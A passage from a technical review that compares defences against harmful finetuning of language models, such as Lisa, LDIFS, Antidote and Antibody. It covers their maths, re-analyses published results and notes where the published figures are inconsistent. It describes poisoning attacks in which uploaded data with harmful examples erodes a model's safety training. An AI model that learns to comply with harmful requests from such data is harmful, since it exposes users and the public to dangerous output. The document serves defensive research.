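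$$(w-4)+\rho\,w=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{4}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ = 1 the weight moves to 2, and with ρ = 3 it moves only to 1. Without a penalty it would move to 4, where the user loss is zero and the safety loss is 8.

In the second cycle, the safety phase moves the weight from w back to w̃ = ρw/(1 + ρ), and the user phase then moves it to (4 + ρw̃)/(1 + ρ). Repeating these two steps gives the following positions.

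| Position of the weight after | ρ = 0 (BSO) | ρ = 1 | ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user phase | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Second safety phase | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second user phase | 4 | 2.5 | 1.56 |
| Safety phase, after many cycles | 0 | 1.33 | 1.71 |
| User phase, after many cycles | 4 | 2.67 | 2.29 |

Under BSO, the model swings between the two extremes indefinitely, and the customer receives it at the user-data extreme. The proximal term narrows the swing. After many cycles, the larger ρ leaves the final model closer to the best compromise at 2, but the model takes longer to get there, which matters when a run has only a few cycles. The example solves each phase exactly, whereas real training takes a limited number of steps, so the swing under BSO would be smaller in practice, and smaller still with a low learning rate.

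### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa converges if ρ is greater than L, the smoothness constant of the two losses. Moving the weights by a distance d changes either loss's gradient by at most Ld. Both losses in the example above have L = 1.

The proof tracks a single quantity, the sum of the two losses plus the penalty between the two latest checkpoints:

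$$D_t=f(\tilde w_t)+h(w_t)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\tilde w_t-w_t\rVert^2$$

In every cycle, D falls by at least (ρ − L)/2 times the squared distances that the two checkpoints have moved since the previous cycle. If ρ exceeds L, each movement costs some of D. Since D can't fall for ever, the movements must shrink to zero. The two phases also obey the identity

$$\nabla f(\tilde w_{t+1})+\nabla h(w_{t+1})=-\rho\,(w_{t+1}-w_t)$$

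so once the checkpoints stop moving, the two gradients cancel. How fast this happens depends on the shape of the losses near the limit. In the best case it takes a finite number of cycles, and in the worst case the error shrinks more and more slowly.

The theorem assumes that the losses have a lower bound and smooth gradients, and that at least some of the checkpoints approach a limit. D must also satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a mild condition on its shape near that limit. The proof treats each phase as solved exactly, while the experiments take 100 or 900 steps with a standard optimiser.

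Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the summed loss, where its gradient is zero. Their formula gives a weaker condition, because it adds the gradient of f at one checkpoint to the gradient of h at the other. In the example with ρ = 1, the gradients at 1.33 and 2.67 cancel, but the customer's model is at 2.67, where the gradient of the summed loss is 1.33. BSO also meets the condition from the first cycle if each phase is solved exactly, since each gradient is then zero at its own checkpoint. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why Lisa should be safer than BSO. The proof needs ρ to exceed L, but Lisa can converge without this, as it does in the example with ρ = 1.

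Experiments support the proximal term better. Huang and colleagues measured the gradient of the summed loss at a single set of weights during real training. Under BSO the gradient shrank at first and then grew, but with a large ρ it kept approaching zero.

Even at a true stationary point of the summed loss, the model may be unsafe. The user loss h still includes the harmful examples, so this point is a compromise between refusing and complying. The safety loss f covers only the provider's own prompts.

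### Results on Llama2-7B

The main experiments date from 2024 and use small models that are now old. The central comparison repeats the poisoning test, which finetunes Llama2-7B on 5,000 SST-2 examples, with defences added. Lisa and BSO reuse the 10,000 BeaverTails examples from the model's safety training during finetuning. The middle columns give the harmful score on 1,000 unseen prompts at each poison ratio, and the last column gives the average accuracy across the five ratios.

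| Method | No poison | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.6 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 95.32% |
| BSO (100/900) | 34.3 | 46.0 | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.6 | 95.18% |
| VLGuard | 33.8 | 42.0 | 43.9 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 95.34% |
| EWC | 38.3 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 18.23% |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 94.75% |

At a poison ratio of 10%, the harmful score was 51.6 with SFT and 40.2 with Lisa. A fairer measure of the defence is how much the poison raised the score compared with finetuning on clean data. The increase was 17.0 points with SFT and 5.3 with Lisa, so Lisa prevented about two-thirds of it. Accuracy was 94.95% with SFT and 94.84% with Lisa, a difference too small to be meaningful on 872 test sentences.

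Lisa can't make the model safer than it was before finetuning. The safety-trained model started with a harmful score of 33.9, so even a defence that fully preserved its safety would have left about a third of the answers flagged as harmful.

Lisa's protection weakened only slowly as the share of harmful data rose. With 90% harmful data, its harmful score was 45.3, compared with 53.2 for SFT. The loss of accuracy was more noticeable with smaller uploads. With 1,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful, Lisa had a harmful score of 34.8 and an accuracy of 91.28%, compared with 44.7 and 95.07% for SFT. A smaller upload means fewer training steps and therefore fewer cycles, and the proximal term limits how much the model can learn in each cycle.

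Lisa also works alongside other defences. After the BeaverTails classifier had filtered a half-harmful upload, SFT still reached a harmful score of 41.2, while Lisa reached 33.7, about the level of the model before finetuning. Huang and colleagues also combined Lisa with their earlier method, Vaccine, which disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training so that it learns to refuse more robustly. The combination lowered the average harmful score from 39.58 to 32.86 and accuracy by 0.8 points.

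The absolute harmful scores are imprecise, since they varied by a few points between experiments with nominally the same settings. At 10% poison, SFT scored 51.6 in the main comparison and 46.2 in the filtering experiment, while Lisa scored 40.2 and 37.3. Lisa's score was therefore lower than SFT's by about 11 points in the first experiment and about 9 in the second.

### Why EWC failed

EWC, or elastic weight consolidation, is an older method against forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed holding the weights that matter most for an old task close to their old values while leaving the others freer to change. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the loss as

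$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

The factor Fᵢ (the Fisher information) is large when a small change in weight i would noticeably change the model's predictions on the old task.

The version of EWC that Huang and colleagues tested leaves out these factors. It penalises the plain squared distance from the safety-trained model, which makes it the same as L2SP. Its average accuracy was 18.23%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. A model finetuned only on safety data scored 3.56%, presumably because it rarely answered with just "positive" or "negative". The EWC model had probably learned little of this answer format.

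Such low accuracy would be expected from a penalty so strong that the model could hardly move, but that model should also have stayed as safe as it started. Instead, EWC's harmful score rose to 46.5 with 30% poison, and even on clean data it was higher than SFT's. In an ablation in the same paper, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, Huang and colleagues ran Lisa with the proximal term but no safety data. By their account, this term also holds the model near its starting point. This version reached 87.02% accuracy and an average harmful score of 32.46, better than EWC on both counts. Two such similar penalties should not differ by almost 70 points in accuracy. The most likely causes are a badly chosen penalty strength or a fault in the EWC run, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a fixed weight penalty can work.

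### What each part of Lisa contributes

The full ablation on SST-2, averaged over the same five poison ratios, looks like this:

| Version | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.28 | 95.32% |
| Alternation only (BSO) | 46.12 | 95.18% |
| Proximal term only | 32.46 | 87.02% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.58 | 94.75% |

Most of the protection comes from the proximal term. Adding safety data to it raised the harmful score by 7 points and accuracy by almost 8, although one would expect safety data to lower both. A plausible explanation is that alternation keeps moving the reference point to which the proximal term ties the model. The model can then move a little further in each cycle, while the safety data limits the damage. Without safety phases, the model stays tied to its starting weights, which keeps it safe but stops it learning.

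The strength of the penalty sets the balance between safety and accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied ρ at 10% poison, with the usual 100/900 split:

| ρ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Accuracy (%) | 95.41 | 95.87 | 96.33 | 95.87 | 95.07 | 94.61 | 94.50 |

Values up to 0.1 had almost no effect, and most of the improvement came between 0.1 and 1. Raising the value from 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score by another 4.6 points and accuracy by only 0.6. These results favour 10 over the default of 1, but they come from SST-2, which is an easy task. The model only has to answer with one of two words, and it can learn that with very little weight movement.

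The effect of the split between safety steps and user steps depends on the task. The next table compares the same splits on SST-2 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, again at 10% poison.

| Safety/user steps | BSO: harmful score, SST-2 | Lisa: harmful score, SST-2 | Lisa: accuracy, SST-2 | Lisa: accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.56% | 4.3% |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.61% | 18.7% |
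| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.38% | 17.3% |
| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.07% | 14.3% |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.01% | 4.2% |

Lisa depends much less on the split than BSO does, as Huang and colleagues intended. The last row shows the proximal term used without safety data. That version still learned most of the task on SST-2, but its accuracy on GSM8K was 4.2%, no better than the 4.3% of a model that had never trained on the problems.

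GSM8K accuracy also fell as the share of user steps grew, from 18.7% to 14.3%. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rises with the share of user steps on both tasks, but only the SST-2 figures support this, and only weakly. They explain the last row by saying that, with few safety steps, the reference point hardly moves between user phases, so the model stays close to where it started. This may also explain the drop in GSM8K accuracy.

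### Mathematics and other tasks

The cost in accuracy is easier to see on GSM8K, where 5,000 examples with 10% poison gave these results for three base models.

| Model | Harmful score: SFT | Harmful score: Lisa | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 53.8 | 35.0 | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama2-7B | 52.3 | 36.8 | 22.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 36.7 | 24.3% | 28.0% |

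Lisa lowered the harmful score by 10 to 19 points. It also lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on two of the models, Llama2-7B and OPT-2.7B. As a result, Llama2-7B solved about a fifth fewer problems than it would have without Lisa, and OPT-2.7B solved nearly two-thirds fewer.

Mistral-7B improved instead, for unclear reasons. Safety training had already greatly reduced its accuracy, since a version without it reached 34.6% after the same finetuning. This left room for improvement, but neither BSO nor VLGuard recovered any of the lost accuracy. Training went through the 5,000 examples 50 times, so the proximal term may have reduced overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning the method. The gain may also be partly chance. Lisa's accuracy on Llama2-7B was 17.9% in this comparison and 14.3% in the table of step splits, apparently under the same settings, and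 that gap is almost as large as the effects discussed here.

On Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues added two tasks. Lisa scored 2.3 points below SFT on AG News, where the model classifies news stories by topic, and 4.3 points below it on AlpacaEval, where ChatGPT compares the model's answers to general requests with those of an older model. The AlpacaEval test has only 122 prompts, so the 4.3-point loss could be noise. Averaged over all four tasks, accuracy was 63.94% with SFT and 63.74% with Lisa. The averages are close only because Lisa's gains on SST-2 and GSM8K offset most of the losses on the other two.

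None of these tests would reveal over-refusal. Lisa gives a tenth of its training steps to safety data, and in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments a similar share, 2,000 examples in 22,000, was enough to cause over-refusal. The comparison is loose because most of their safety answers were refusals, while BeaverTails also has safe answers that explain or advise. Still, a provider should test for over-refusal before using Lisa on any model that customers will chat with.

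### Time, memory and stated limitations

Huang and colleagues measured time and memory on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Method | Time for 1,000 steps | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 115.5 s | 47.97 GB |
| BSO | 119.2 s | 50.85 GB |
| VLGuard | 122.3 s | 48.48 GB |
| Lisa | 125.1 s | 51.11 GB |

Lisa took 8.3% longer per step than SFT, and only 900 of every 1,000 steps train on the user's data. Training on the user's data for as many steps as SFT does would therefore take about 20% more time overall, compared with 27% more for mixing in 1,000 safety examples.

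Lisa also needed 3.14 GB more memory than SFT. Huang and colleagues attribute this to storing the checkpoint, but BSO, which has no proximal term and so doesn't need a checkpoint, used 2.88 GB more than SFT. Unless their BSO code stores one anyway, most of the increase has another source. Neither overhead is large for a single run, and the proximal term's overhead depends on the number of trainable weights, not on the size of the upload.

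The limitation Huang and colleagues stress most is that the provider incurs this overhead again for every finetuning request. A defence built into the original safety training adds overhead only once, and they consider that approach preferable in principle, though technically harder. They also tested Lisa only on models whose safety training was supervised finetuning. Commercial developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the researchers lacked the computing resources to test Lisa on models trained that way. They acknowledge that their tasks were simple and suggest trying conversation and agents. Other groups have since run Lisa on newer models.

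## Lisa and LDIFS tested under the same conditions

The original LDIFS experiments used image models, and the original Lisa experiments did not include LDIFS, so neither shows which method protects a language model better. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) tested both on the same model and poisoned data. Both defences lowered the harmful score, but they lost much of their effect once training was long or fast enough for the model to learn the user's task.

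### Who ran the comparison, and with which settings

Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Lisa, also led this work, which proposes a newer, competing method called Antidote. Antidote leaves the finetuning run unchanged and repairs the model afterwards. It feeds harmful examples to the finetuned model, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activation it receives, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The case for this kind of repair is stronger if defences applied during finetuning are fragile, so the researchers had a reason to look for settings in which Lisa and LDIFS fail. They probably ran Lisa correctly, since Huang had led its development, but the team had no one with the same connection to LDIFS.

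The researchers safety-trained Llama2-7B on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and then finetuned it on 5,000 user examples, 20% of them harmful. They trained for 20 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a LoRA rank of 256 (the original Lisa experiments used a rank of 8). They measured the harmful score on 1,000 unseen prompts.

The model's safeguards were weak from the start. Its harmful score was 52.3 after SFT on clean SST-2 data, and about the same after finetuning on poisoned mathematics data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which hardly changes the model. SFT on SST-2 with 20% harmful data raised the score to 79.4, so a defence that prevented all the damage from the harmful examples would lower it by about 27 points.

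Huang and colleagues ran Lisa at its default penalty strength, ρ = 1, without tuning. For LDIFS, they tried five values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1 and chose 0.0001, but they don't say by what criterion or on which task. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tested Lisa with ρ at 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and chose 0.1 as the best balance between safety and task performance. In the original Lisa experiments on SST-2, however, 0.1 gave almost no protection. The right value evidently depends on the model and the training set-up, so an untuned run may be too strict or too lax.

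The LDIFS penalty weight, λ, is no easier to transfer between studies. Kaczér and colleagues used λ = 1 in their test on emergent misalignment and saw little effect on either safety or learning. In this comparison, a value 10,000 times smaller almost stopped the model from learning mathematics. The two teams probably computed the penalty on different scales. For instance, one may have summed over thousands of activations while the other averaged over them.

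### A sentiment task hides the cost

Each cell below gives the harmful score followed by the finetune accuracy, with 20% harmful data throughout.

| Task | SFT | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.4 / 95.18% | 68.2 / 93.23% | 72.3 / 93.23% |
| AG News (news topics) | 79.6 / 92.70% | 74.8 / 90.80% | 69.6 / 87.10% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 77.8 / 21.9% | 73.2 / 21.9% | 68.5 / 6.1% |
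| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 73.8 / 43.27% | 65.2 / 39.90% | 66.6 / 39.81% |
| Mean, as published | 77.65 / 63.26% | 72.45 / 61.92% | 69.25 / 56.56% |
| Mean, recalculated | 77.65 / 63.26% | 70.35 / 61.46% | 69.25 / 56.56% |

The preprint's averages for Lisa don't match its own rows. When corrected, Lisa's average harmful score is 7.3 points below SFT's rather than 5.2, and only about one point above that of LDIFS. The text also understates Antidote's average loss of accuracy across learning rates, giving 0.38 points when the table gives 3.46.

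LDIFS seems to reduce accuracy by two points on SST-2. On GSM8K, it reduces accuracy from 21.9% with SFT to 6.1%. A model trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which barely changed it, solved about 4% of the GSM8K problems, so the improvement with LDIFS was only about a tenth of that with SFT.

LDIFS reduces accuracy more on GSM8K than on SST-2 because GSM8K requires the model to change more. A pretrained model can already tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, so SST-2 mainly teaches it a one-word answer format, and the feature penalty in LDIFS allows such a small change. GSM8K requires a chain of arithmetic steps in which one mistake spoils the result. Llama2-7B starts out poor at this and probably needs larger changes, which the penalty discourages. Testing LDIFS only on sentiment would therefore miss nearly all of the lost accuracy.

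The four-task average also understates how much accuracy LDIFS loses on mathematics, because it combines that loss with smaller losses on three easier tasks. GSM8K, the mathematics task, accounts for nearly three-fifths of the total accuracy that LDIFS loses in the table.

Which defence was safer depended on the model. With Mistral-7B on SST-2, Lisa had a harmful score of 65.3 and LDIFS 69.5, compared with 80.3 for SFT. With Gemma-7B, LDIFS had the lower score, 72.7 against 75.4 for Lisa and 80.9 for SFT, but it was almost 3 points less accurate than the other two.

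### More harmful examples

Huang and colleagues also varied the poison ratio on SST-2.

| Method | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.3 | 76.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 95.00% |
| Lisa | 53.0 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 72.1 | 93.12% |
| LDIFS | 51.7 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 93.53% |

When 5% of the data was harmful, Lisa prevented about two-thirds of the rise that harmful examples caused under SFT. At 50%, it prevented about a third. LDIFS prevented between a quarter and just over a third at every ratio, so Lisa no longer had a lead at 50%.

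*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Lisa declines because it cannot give harmful examples less weight than useful ones. The provider would therefore need more safety data as the harmful share grows, but doesn't know that share in advance. This explanation fits the table, although in the original experiments Lisa's harmful score rose much more slowly as the poison ratio increased.

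### More training

The next results are for GSM8K with 20% harmful data and different numbers of epochs. Each cell again gives the harmful score and then the accuracy.

| Epochs | SFT | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 / 21.0% | 55.4 / 4.5% | 56.7 / 4.9% |
| 5 | 78.9 / 25.8% | 54.8 / 4.5% | 61.5 / 5.0% |
| 10 | 79.9 / 26.5% | 71.5 / 21.7% | 64.9 / 5.7% |
| 20 | 77.8 / 21.9% | 73.2 / 21.9% | 68.5 / 6.1% |
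| 40 | 78.7 / 24.6% | 75.0 / 24.4% | 72.4 / 6.1% |

Most of Lisa's apparent protection after five epochs is there because the model has hardly changed. Its harmful score is 24 points below SFT's, but it has learned no mathematics. Between 5 and 10 epochs it learns the task, and its harmful score rises by almost 17 points.

LDIFS has a worse problem, because the model gradually learned to comply with harmful requests while learning almost no mathematics. Between 1 and 40 epochs, its harmful score rose by 15.7 points and its accuracy by 1.2. Harmful answers therefore seem to need smaller changes in the features than mathematics does, which is the opposite of what LDIFS relies on.

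Lisa's accuracy changed just as abruptly on SST-2 when the researchers varied the size of the upload and kept the training at 20 epochs.

| Training examples | SFT | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 / 92.20% | 52.8 / 26.72% | 55.7 / 87.73% |
| 1,000 | 76.9 / 94.72% | 52.4 / 33.72% | 64.6 / 91.17% |
| 2,000 | 77.8 / 94.27% | 54.0 / 49.54% | 67.1 / 92.32% |
| 3,000 | 80.7 / 94.50% | 64.3 / 91.17% | 68.9 / 92.43% |
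| 5,000 | 79.4 / 95.18% | 68.2 / 93.23% | 72.3 / 93.23% |

With 1,000 examples, the Lisa model did worse than random guessing, so it must often have failed to answer in the right format. With 3,000, it had learned the task, and its harmful score was 12 points higher.

The two tables are consistent if one counts an example each time the model trains on it. On GSM8K, Lisa had learned nothing after 25,000 examples but had learned most of what it would learn by 50,000. On SST-2, its accuracy was 33.72% after 20,000 examples, 49.54% after 40,000 and 91.17% after 60,000. On both tasks, Lisa learned little until around 50,000 examples.

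In the original Lisa experiments, by contrast, 1,000 examples were enough for 91.28% accuracy on SST-2. The LoRA rank may explain the difference. LoRA code usually multiplies the correction BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a fixed setting, in this case 4. At rank 256 this factor is 1/64, so the adapter weights have to move further to change the model by a given amount, and Lisa's proximal term penalises that movement. The default ρ = 1 may therefore have been a much stricter limit here than at rank 8. If so, part of Lisa's failure on small uploads comes from an untuned setting rather than from the method.

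### Comparing the defences at equal accuracy

A defence that slows all learning will lower the harmful score, but so will SFT with a lower learning rate, which needs no safety data or extra computation. A fair test therefore compares the harmful scores of the defence and SFT at equal task accuracy.

*Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), a study of models that send each token through only some of their parts, comes close to this. For each competing defence, the researchers chose the setting with the lowest harmful score that reduced accuracy by no more than 1%. Their tuning results show that this limit can greatly affect a defence's score. On a summarisation task where undefended finetuning reached 49.3% accuracy, one setting of Antidote gave a harmful score of 40 at 48.7% accuracy, and a slightly stronger setting gave 18 at 48.1%. Only the first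 was within the limit, so Antidote entered the comparison with a score of 40.

Huang and colleagues don't compare Lisa, LDIFS and SFT at equal accuracy, but their results for different learning rates on GSM8K make it possible.

| Learning rate | SFT | Lisa | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8 / 4.3% | 52.3 / 4.0% | 53.2 / 4.0% |
| 10⁻⁶ | **70.3 / 14.0%** | 55.0 / 5.7% | 56.1 / 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 80.1 / 23.1% | **64.4 / 13.6%** | 59.0 / 5.4% |
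| 10⁻⁴ | 77.8 / 21.9% | 73.2 / 21.9% | 68.5 / 6.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 79.8 / 23.3% | 77.3 / 24.7% | **78.5 / 14.1%** |

The three cells in bold all have an accuracy of about 14%. At that accuracy, the harmful score is 70.3 for SFT, 64.4 for Lisa and 78.5 for LDIFS. Lisa is therefore about 6 points safer than SFT run at a lower learning rate, and LDIFS is about 8 points less safe. LDIFS looks like the safest of the three in the 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ rows, but only because it has learned so little.

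Lisa's advantage was smaller when the model had learned more. At 21.9% accuracy, its harmful score was 4.6 points below SFT's, but at the highest learning rate it was only 2.5 points below, with slightly better accuracy. The epoch results are consistent with this. After 10 epochs, Lisa had 21.7% accuracy and a harmful score 5 points lower than SFT's after one epoch, when SFT had already reached 21.0% accuracy.

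On SST-2, training on less data without a defence (SFT) does about as well as either method. With 100 examples, SFT had a harmful score of 65.5 and an accuracy of 92.20%, compared with 67.1 and 92.32% for LDIFS with 2,000 examples, and 64.3 and 91.17% for Lisa with 3,000. These accuracies are too close to tell apart. A provider could therefore have matched both defences on this task by discarding 98% of a 5,000-example upload, but that wouldn't work for a task where the customer needs the rest of the data.

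Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for the difference between two harmful scores is about 4 points, assuming independent samples. The 6-point and 8-point gaps at 14% accuracy exceed this margin, but it doesn't include variation between training runs, which may be considerable. In the epoch table, SFT's accuracy falls from 26.5% to 21.9% and then rises to 24.6%, with no obvious reason for the dip. Lisa ties with SFT at 20 epochs, where the dip occurs, but is 4.8 points less accurate at 10 epochs.

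Two results are more reliable because they recur across many runs. Lisa had a lower harmful score than SFT in every poisoned run on Llama2-7B, whatever the poison ratio, learning rate, number of epochs or size of the upload. LDIFS failed to learn GSM8K in eight of the nine distinct runs in the two GSM8K tables. The exact size of Lisa's advantage at equal accuracy is less certain, and establishing it would take several runs per setting.

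### Time and memory

*Antibody*, which proposes another defence, also reports measurements for Lisa. The two sets of measurements used different graphics processors and different amounts of data, so figures should only be compared within a set.

| Measured in | Method | Finetuning time | Finetuning memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antidote* | SFT | 0.78 hours | 33.06 GB |
| *Antidote* | Lisa | 0.80 hours | 52.95 GB |
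| *Antidote* | LDIFS | 1.19 hours | 64.53 GB |
| *Antibody* | SFT | 0.26 hours | 40.10 GB |
| *Antibody* | Lisa | 0.26 hours | 53.87 GB |

LDIFS took 53% longer than SFT, as expected, since it also runs every batch through a reference model. Lisa took almost no extra time, probably because its safety steps replaced some of the user steps instead of adding to them.

In the *Antibody* measurements, ordinary safety training used 53.68 GB of memory, almost exactly as much as Lisa. The extra memory there probably comes from the longer answers in the safety examples. In the *Antidote* measurements, safety training used only 35.45 GB, which leaves most of Lisa's extra 20 GB unexplained. A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so the code may have copied the whole model when copying the adapter would have been enough. The LDIFS code may have done the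 same, since LDIFS used almost twice as much memory as SFT and doesn't need a second copy of the model with LoRA either.

### Antibody: making harmful examples count for less

Lisa and LDIFS limit how far the model drifts during finetuning, regardless of which examples cause the drift. *Antibody* tries to weaken the effect of harmful examples, with one change to the safety training and another to the finetuning.

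The first change uses harmful examples that the provider holds. Let L_harm be the model's loss on harmful answers, which is high when the model is unlikely to give them. During safety training, the method adds a penalty on the amount by which this loss could fall if the weights moved a short distance ε:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sharp}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)-\min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\phi)\;\approx\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert$$

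The approximation holds for small ε. A low penalty means that the harmful loss is nearly flat around the model's weights, so a harmful example in the customer's upload produces only a small gradient at first. The strength of the penalty changes at every step. If g_a is the gradient of the ordinary safety loss and g_s the gradient of the penalty, the update follows g_a + λg_s, with

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\;\xi-\frac{g_s\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\right)$$

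and ξ set to 5. When ordinary safety training already flattens the harmful loss quickly enough, λ is zero. When the two gradients are unrelated, λ is 5.

Flatness alone doesn't make a model safe. A model that already complies with every harmful request also has a small harmful gradient, because it has little left to learn from harmful answers. The ordinary safety loss rules out such a model, but Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) use one temporarily in *Jailbreak to Protect*. They attach an adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests, train the customer's adapter alongside it, and then remove the first adapter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found that both harmful and harmless data pushed a safety-trained model's weights in an unsafe direction, but hardly pushed the temporarily unsafe model in that direction.

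Small harmful gradients can still add up over thousands of steps. Antibody's second change therefore gives each example in a batch its own weight during finetuning. The method compares the probability that the current model gives to the customer's answer, y_i, with the probability it gives to a stock refusal, y_ref:

$$s_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x_i)},\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

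A safety-trained model should prefer the refusal when the prompt is harmful, so a harmful example gets a low score and a low weight. In a batch of four where three useful examples score 2 and one harmful example scores −3, the useful examples get a weight of about 0.333 each and the harmful one gets 0.002, whereas SFT would give each of the four 0.25.

The weighting works only while the model still tends to refuse. To make that tendency last, the safety training includes a third term, which moves the model's weights one small step towards giving harmful answers and trains it to refuse from that position too. When the researchers put 100 openly harmful examples of a different kind into the training data, the scores still separated most harmful examples from useful ones.

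Answer length may also affect the weights. Under the formula as written, longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, whatever they say. The useful answers in SST-2 are one word long, so length alone might be enough to distinguish many harmful examples unless the code corrects for it. GSM8K is a better test because its useful answers are also long.

### Lisa's results in the Antibody experiments

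Lisa is the only drift-limiting defence in *Antibody*'s main tables. The training was much gentler than in the previous comparison, with 1,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.00001 and rank 32. The poison ratio was again 20%. The researchers also built separate sets of harmful prompts for safety training, finetuning and testing, because they had found that these sets overlapped in some earlier studies. The Llama-2-7B results are averages over three runs, except for AlpacaEval, which was run once.

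| Task | SFT | Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.29 / 92.70% | 22.94 / 92.51% | 1.48 / 93.55% |
| AG News | 34.57 / 85.40% | 20.93 / 84.50% | 1.24 / 87.30% |
| GSM8K | 23.94 / 10.90% | 5.86 / 9.23% | 1.24 / 15.07% |
| AlpacaEval | 39.48 / 61.43% | 11.44 / 57.62% | 24.18 / 58.10% |
| Mean | 33.57 / 62.61% | 15.29 / 60.97% | 7.04 / 63.51% |

Lisa more than halved the average harmful score while lowering accuracy by 1.6 points, a better result than in the earlier comparison. It also learned SST-2 from 1,000 examples, even though the learning rate was ten times lower. That fits the explanation based on LoRA rank, because at rank 32, with α again set to 4, LoRA's scaling constant (α divided by rank) is 1/8 instead of 1/64.

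Finetuning on clean GSM8K data gave harmful scores of 2.05 with SFT and 0.95 with Lisa. Lisa thus prevented more than three-quarters of the rise due to harmful examples, but the model trained with it solved 15% fewer problems than the one trained with SFT. The proportional loss was smaller for newer models. Accuracy fell from 64.66% with SFT to 63.90% with Lisa for Qwen-2-7B, and from 56.73% to 54.97% for Gemma-2-9B. These models could probably solve many of the problems before finetuning, so limiting how much they learned reduced their accuracy less.

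Antibody was safer than Lisa on three of the four tasks, but on AlpacaEval its harmful score was twice Lisa's at almost the same accuracy. The comparison favours Antibody because Lisa started from a model with ordinary safety training. On GSM8K, the flat-loss safety training alone lowered the harmful score from 23.94 to 13.02, about half of Antibody's total reduction, and raised accuracy to 16.00%. Adding the weights lowered the harmful score to 4.44 and accuracy to 13.83%. The third term then lowered the harmful score to 1.24 and raised accuracy to 15.07%.

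In a more even comparison, Lisa also starts from a stronger model. Booster, an earlier method that Antibody's safety training closely builds on, penalises how much one step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. The next table shows averages over SST-2, AG News and GSM8K.

| Model | SFT | Lisa | Booster | Booster, then Lisa | Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 31.60 / 63.00% | 16.58 / 62.08% | 13.08 / 65.19% | 1.84 / 62.57% | 1.32 / 65.24% |
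| Qwen-2-7B | 26.47 / 81.25% | 12.54 / 80.61% | 3.21 / 82.65% | 1.67 / 82.98% | 0.72 / 82.95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.58 / 78.44% | 27.01 / 77.60% | 23.27 / 79.14% | 2.72 / 78.71% | 4.71 / 79.16% |

On Gemma-2-9B, neither Lisa nor Booster gave much protection alone, but together they reduced the harmful score from 37.58 to 2.72 with no loss of accuracy compared with SFT. A plausible reason is that Booster slows the learning of harmful answers enough for Lisa's regular safety phases to undo it. On Llama-2-7B, however, adding Lisa to Booster reduced GSM8K accuracy from 16.27% to 12.23%. Lisa helped less when combined with Antidote, which repairs the model after finetuning. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, using Lisa before Antidote lowered the harmful score by another 2.2 points and accuracy by 0.7.

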